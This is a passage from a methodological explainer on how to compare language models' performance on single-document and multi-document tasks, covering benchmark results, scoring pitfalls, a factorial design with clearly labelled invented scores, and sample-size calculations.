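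When several documents make the same point, a model can more easily include the point in a summary than cite every document that makes it. Suppose a point appears in five documents and a model detects each mention with probability 0.5, independently of the others. It has a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of detecting at least one mention, but on average it can cite only half of the documents. A summary can therefore look complete even if the model missed much of the evidence.

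The two conditions differ in both length and number of documents, so the test can't separate their effects. It also has no single-document version, and its documents never contradict each other.

### One paper and several in ScholarQABench

*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) presents ScholarQABench, which has both kinds of task. Three of its datasets contain questions or claims that one scientific paper can settle, and four contain questions that experts wrote for literature reviews. For all seven, a system has to find passages in a collection of 45 million papers before it answers. *Nature* has accepted the study, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026), but the study's main results still concern models from 2024.

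The correctness scores for single-paper and multi-paper questions can't be compared because they use different measures. OpenScholar with GPT-4o scored 74.8 for accuracy on yes-or-no medical questions, 18.7 for word overlap on detailed questions about single papers, and 57.7 on an expert checklist for computer science reviews. The multi-paper score is 17 points lower than the first single-paper score and 39 points higher than the second.

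Citation F1 is the only measure that all seven datasets share. It reflects whether statements have the citations they need and whether the cited passages support them. The table gives the plain average for each group, followed by the two most similar datasets, QASA and ScholarQA-CS. Both ask for long answers about computer science, but QASA's questions concern one paper and ScholarQA-CS's are meant to need several. Unlike ordinary search, OpenScholar also has the model criticize and revise its draft and check its citations.

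| System | One paper (3 datasets) | Several papers (4 datasets) | Drop | QASA | ScholarQA-CS | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with search | 58.4 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 53.6 | 31.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o with OpenScholar | 64.7 | 43.0 | 21.7 | 60.4 | 39.5 | 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with search | 59.1 | 44.5 | 14.6 | 63.6 | 24.5 | 39.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with OpenScholar | 61.9 | 54.9 | 7.0 | 64.2 | 45.9 | 18.3 |

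Every system did worse with several papers, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the datasets. Llama with search had the second-smallest drop in the averages and the largest in the matched pair. OpenScholar roughly halved Llama's drop in both comparisons, so some of the difficulty seems to come from checking and revising citations.

Even the matched pair differs in more than the number of papers. Models received five passages for single-paper tasks and ten for the others, and the questions came from different people. ScholarQA-CS also has only 100 questions. The question writers expected them to need several papers but didn't test this by removing evidence.

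### Newer models

Most tests of newer models cover summaries of one source or of several, but not both. *Faithful by Design* (2026) has Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models summarize single clinical trials, and checks each summary sentence by sentence. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) tests systems on writing research reports that draw on many papers, and no system's geometric mean across the benchmark's measures exceeds 31%. A low score pulls down a geometric mean more than an ordinary mean, so scores of 80, 80 and 5 have an ordinary mean of 55 but a geometric mean of 32.

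*Human researchers are superior to large language models* reports how models performed at different stages of a medical review of 18 papers. DeepSeek, the best model at collecting data from the papers, got 93% of the entries right, but none of the models drafted a satisfactory manuscript. This suggests that writing the review was harder than extracting facts from each paper, though the two stages were judged by different standards.

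*Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials* avoids grading prose by turning the conclusions of medical reviews into multiple-choice questions. Each question comes with 1 to 20 study abstracts, so reporting scores by number of abstracts would allow a direct comparison of single-document and multi-document performance. But multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can explain a disagreement or cite its sources.

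### How the measure changes the gap

Whether single-document or multi-document summaries score higher can depend on the measure. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) scores one GPT model's summaries with two programs that estimate how well the source supports a summary. The SummaC score fell from 45.5 for single news articles to 26.8 for sets of articles, while the AlignScore result rose from 83.5 to 86.8. Both programs scored the same summaries, so at least one of these differences is a poor guide to how faithful the summaries were.

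Word overlap can mislead in another way. In the film test, GPT-4's summaries best matched the balance of the original reviews, but they shared fewer words with the staff's summaries than most other models' summaries did. One reason may be that they were about four times as long.

When a language model does the grading, scores can depend heavily on whether partial matches count as correct. Belem and colleagues counted them as correct. Counting them as wrong would change the scores by less than 5 points for news but by up to about 30 for conversations, far more than the effect of going from two documents to ten. If single-document summaries had few partial matches and multi-document summaries had many, this choice alone could create or hide a large gap between their scores. The coverage prompt in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025)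 requires the judge to mark each answer found in a summary as sufficient or insufficient, with no partial credit.

The judge's grades also have to match human grades. In *Summary of a Haystack*, GPT-4o's coverage grades correlated at 0.72 with human grades, close to the 0.77 between human graders, while GPT-3.5's correlated at only 0.50. Grading 200 summaries cost about $7 with GPT-4o and $325 with people. This agreement is encouraging, but it was measured only on multi-document summaries. A fair comparison of the two tasks would require the judge to be equally accurate on single-document summaries.

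A model used as a judge can also give inflated scores to systems that resemble it. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a system that filters its own statements with models related to those that grade them. The system scored 0.91 for faithfulness, compared with 0.85 for the closest rival. The paper acknowledges the possible bias and reports that human graders ranked the systems in the same order.

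Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to those of other experts 51% or 70% of the time, depending on the model. But Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, compared with 424 for the experts. The graders valued the extra breadth and detail, so the result doesn't show which answers they would prefer at equal length.

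## Designing a comparison that isolates document count

A tester can attribute a drop in scores to the number of documents only if two versions of a context differ in nothing else. The strongest comparison presents the same evidence in the same order and at the same length, once as one document and once as several. Levy and colleagues describe an ideal experiment of this kind but call their own datasets a convenient approximation, because removing documents also changed the distractors.

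### The same text as one document and as several

Natural text makes this comparison hard. If a tester joins the reports of Alder Foods, Birch Tools and Cedar Freight into one document, "the company" could mean any of the three, and Cedar's note that its figures are in thousands seems to cover Alder's figures too. Adding names and units removes the ambiguity but changes the wording and length. Splitting one long report may separate a phrase such as "the factory described above" from the description it refers to.

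Text written for the test can avoid both problems. If every passage names its company, period and units, it makes sense in any document. The tester can then label the passages "Section 1", "Section 2" and so on in one version, and "Document 1", "Document 2" and so on in the other. The first version opens with a line introducing one report, and the second with a line of the same length introducing a set of reports. Only the opening line and the labels then indicate how many documents there are.

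In *MDBench*, Peper, Qiu and colleagues (2025) show that a language model can produce suitable passages. They started with tables, had GPT-4o edit them so that questions required several rows, and then had it turn each row into a document of about 270 tokens. A human checker judged 87% of the automatically approved examples valid, so a tester would still have to review the output.

The labels should differ as little as possible, because formatting alone can change scores. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that results depend on which character separates items in a prompt. Telling the model which character to expect raised average scores by 1.5% to 27.9%.

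### Studies that come close

No published study seems to have made exactly this comparison and measured accuracy. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) comes closest. It gave four small models 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed claim, either as one record or as four, in the same order. It then measured that side's share of the probability a model gave to the two opposing answers. Splitting words from one source into four records raised this share by 10 to 33 percentage points, and merging words from four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

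Four records also need more headings than one, which added 43 to 63 tokens. In a second version, both prompts had six slots and the same headings, separators and total token count. The evidence filled one slot in one prompt and four in the other. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points, so the extra headings probably caused part of the original effect.

The direction wasn't consistent either. In a test with invented products, splitting text from one source raised the share by 27 points for Phi-4-mini but lowered it by 4 for Mistral-7B. Merging text from four sources lowered Qwen3-8B's share by 41 points in one order and raised it by 50 in the reverse order. These two changes average to a rise of 4 points, which obscures how large each one was.

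The study shows that record boundaries can change a model's response even when the words stay the same, but not that they make its answers less accurate. Four independent sources are better evidence than one, so a model can reasonably give more weight to four records. A test of accuracy should use questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on the number of sources, such as which company had the highest operating margin.

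Peper and colleagues measured correct answers with and without the numbered "Document" tags in their contexts. Removing the tags lowered GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points and GPT-3.5's by 4.8. Marking the boundaries therefore seems to have helped, though a tester would expect the opposite if boundaries themselves made questions harder. However, documents without tags are still separate texts, and a model may find them harder to follow than one well-organized document.

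In *MDCR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared one document with several by removing documents. Their questions ask what a person qualifies for, given two to five descriptions of scholarships or jobs. For the single-document version, they kept one description and shortened the person's profile to match. With several documents, accuracy was 5.9% lower on whether the person could get at least one scholarship or job, and 32.9% lower on the maximum number the person could get. The second figure probably exaggerates the difficulty of using several documents, because adding documents also makes the answer harder to guess. With one document the answer can only be 0 or 1, so a random guess is right half the time. With five documents there are six possible answers, so a random guess is right a sixth of the time.

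### Varying four quantities separately

Comparing the same text as one document and as several shows whether document boundaries matter at one length and for one kind of question. It doesn't explain results like those in *AGORA* (2026), a test of reasoning over workplace documents. GPT-5.5's accuracy there fell from 54.8% to 38.5% when the pool of documents grew, although the questions, evidence and correct answers stayed the same. The larger pool had more documents, more text and probably more plausible distractors, and any of these could have caused the fall.

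A *factorial design* separates such causes by testing every combination of the chosen values. Suppose that a context consists of 64 self-contained passages of 250 tokens, each about a different warehouse, and that four neighboring passages hold the evidence. The tester can then vary the four quantities as follows:

| Quantity | Low | High | How to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length (L) | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | Add unrelated passages on both sides of the evidence |
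| Document count (N) | 8 | 32 | Add boundaries elsewhere in the text |
| Fan-in (k) | 1 | 4 | Move three boundaries so that they separate the evidence passages |
| Hops | No chain | 4 | Ask a different question about the same passages |

This gives 16 combinations. At a given length, N and k depend only on where the document boundaries fall, so the words and their order stay the same. Every version should contain the same number of similar distractors, such as 12 other warehouses with a stated floor area. Otherwise, longer contexts would also be more confusing. The evidence should stay in the middle of the context, and separate runs should place it near the beginning and the end.

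To test the effect of hops, a comparison can use passages that each give a warehouse's floor area and its supplier. "Which of these four warehouses is the largest?" requires four facts, which can be found in any order. A chain question starts at one warehouse and follows the suppliers through four passages. The first question names four candidates, so a guess is right 25% of the time, while the answer to the chain question is harder to guess. The effect of hops is therefore less certain than the other three effects, which are measured by comparing each question with itself.

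The comparison can't hold every variable fixed. Dividing the same total length among more documents makes them shorter on average, and a longer context puts more text between the evidence and the question. When k = 4, two of the evidence documents contain only one passage, so some distractor documents should be equally short. Otherwise, a model could use document length to find the evidence.

### A worked example with invented scores

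The following scores are invented. They are for questions with k = 4 and no chain, so only length and document count vary.

| | 8 documents | 32 documents | Effect of more documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 tokens | 80% | 76% | −4 points |
| 64,000 tokens | 70% | 58% | −12 points |
| Effect of more text | −10 points | −18 points | |

The average effects are

- document count: (−4 − 12) / 2 = −8 points
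- length: (−10 − 18) / 2 = −14 points.

The *interaction* measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other. Here it is −12 − (−4) = −8 points, so the extra documents lower the score by 8 points more in the long context than in the short one. The average effect, also −8 points, therefore doesn't describe either length well.

Suppose that a benchmark has only the two extreme cells, with 8 documents in a short context and 32 in a long one, and that its scores are 80% and 58%. It would be wrong to attribute the whole 22-point drop to the number of documents, because adding documents without adding text lowers the score by only 4 or 12 points. A reader couldn't tell this from the two scores alone, since they would be the same if length caused the entire drop.

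Comparing the other two cells is misleading in the opposite direction. The score is 70% with 8 documents in a long context and 76% with 32 documents in a short one, so more documents seem to raise the score by 6 points, although they lower it at each length.

### Controls for the remaining doubts

The no-context baseline shows how often a model can answer correctly from memory or by guessing. On MADQA, it averaged 11.2% across six models. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* attributes about 3 points of this to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers and the other 8 to facts in the training data. When both versions of a test use the same questions, memory can only shrink the gap between their scores. If a model already knows 30% of the answers, a 10-point drop on the remaining questions lowers its overall score by 7 points.

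The evidence-only condition tests whether a gap depends on distractors. If a model still does worse when four evidence passages are in four documents instead of one, distractors can't fully explain the gap. If the gap disappears, the distractors or the length they add are probably responsible. *DocHop-QA* (2025) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B had trouble combining evidence from several scientific documents even when it received the correct excerpts, but this comparison used only 50 questions.

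The tester can check whether a question labelled k = 4 needs all four documents by removing each piece of evidence in turn, as in *REALHOP*. The tester should do this in every version, because a change in format might change which shortcuts a model uses.

Shuffling the documents shows whether a result depends on their order. When Peper and colleagues did this, GPT-4o's score fell by 6.6 points and GPT-3.5's by 10.5, more than when they removed the tags. Levy and colleagues didn't test the effect of order. A fair comparison would use several random orders for each question, and the same orders in the one-document and several-document versions. Self-contained passages can be shuffled this way, but shuffling the sections of an ordinary report could make it incoherent.

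### How many questions the test needs

A test with too few questions can easily miss a real gap. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. The calculations here aim for 80% power with a 5% risk of finding a gap where none exists, as in an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

If the two groups contain different questions, the number needed in each group is

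n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected accuracies and δ is the gap to detect. The 5% risk gives z₁ = 1.960, and 80% power gives z₂ = 0.842. Near 50% accuracy, detecting a 5-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 questions per group. LongBench v2 has 175 single-document questions and 125 multi-document questions.

If the same questions appear in both versions, the tester can compare each answer with its counterpart. Let d be the share of pairs that disagree, meaning that the model is right in one version and wrong in the other. The number of pairs needed is

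n = (z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²))² / δ².

If the model answers 20% of the questions correctly in only one of the two formats, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 625 question pairs. With a difference of that size, changing the format makes the model miss 12.5% of the questions it had answered correctly before the change and correctly answer 7.5% that it had missed, with both percentages taken over all questions.

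Pairing helps because some questions are hard in any format. With separate groups, one group may happen to get more of them, but with pairs both versions contain the same ones. In terms of variance,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when a model tends to get the same questions right in both versions. If its results on the two versions were unrelated and its accuracy were near 50%, about half of the pairs would have one right and one wrong answer, and pairing would barely reduce the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparisons in general because they reduce noise without extra work.

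Matching answers can narrow the margin of error on a result such as the fall in *AGORA*, which was 16 points, or 17 of 104 questions. If the two scores came from separate groups, the 95% margin would be about 13 points either way. With matched answers, the margin would be about 10 points if 30% of the pairs disagreed, and 7 if the only changes were 17 right answers that became wrong.

Several complications change the number of questions needed:

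- **Interactions.** An interaction combines the errors of four scores, not two. With different questions in each cell, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 3,140 questions per cell, twice as many as a simple gap.
- **Shared documents.** Questions about the same text tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, which has many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error. Getting the original precision back would take about nine times as many questions if their grouping stayed the same, so new documents are more useful than extra questions about old ones.
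- **Random variation in answers.** A model may answer the same question differently on another attempt. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers to each instead of using one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The ten answers still count as one question.
- **Many comparisons.** The 16 combinations allow 15 separate effects and interactions. With a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54% if the errors are independent. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

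Small gaps between models should be interpreted cautiously, even on large benchmarks. A 2-point gap is often within the noise on a few thousand questions, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations.

### What to report beside the two scores

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review recommends testing the components of an ability separately and controlling for unrelated tasks that affect the score. For multi-document questions, the components include finding the evidence and combining it, and a long context may be an unrelated difficulty to control for.

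The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, gives similar official guidance in *Best Practice* (2026). The network advises evaluators to define what they want to measure, use power analysis to choose the number of questions, and run each question several times. It also recommends adjusting prompts on questions not used for the final scores. In a test of document count, these adjustments would include the choice of labels and separators.

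A benchmark that reports a single-document score and a multi-document score should also state:

- the median and range of L, N, k and hops in each category, and how the developers determined k
- the source of the questions, any difficulty filter, and the number of questions and separate document sets
- the scoring measure, the grader and the score expected from guessing, with a warning if they differ between categories
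- the no-context and evidence-only scores for both categories
- the share of correct multi-document answers that survive the removal of a piece of evidence
- the order of the documents, the marks between them, and what happened to any text that didn't fit
- the model version, reasoning setting and number of attempts, and whether the model read everything or used a search tool
- the share of missing or unreadable answers
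- the gap in percentage points with a 95% interval, and whether the calculation allowed for matched questions and shared documents.

The report should also state what the interval covers. NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second kind is the relevant one for a general claim about document count, and its interval is wider because another set of questions might have been easier or harder.

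If the invented scores came from 625 matched questions, and the model answered 20% of them correctly at only one of the two document counts, the main result could read: "At 64,000 tokens, increasing the number of documents from 8 to 32 lowered accuracy by 12 points (95% interval for similar questions: 9 to 15)."
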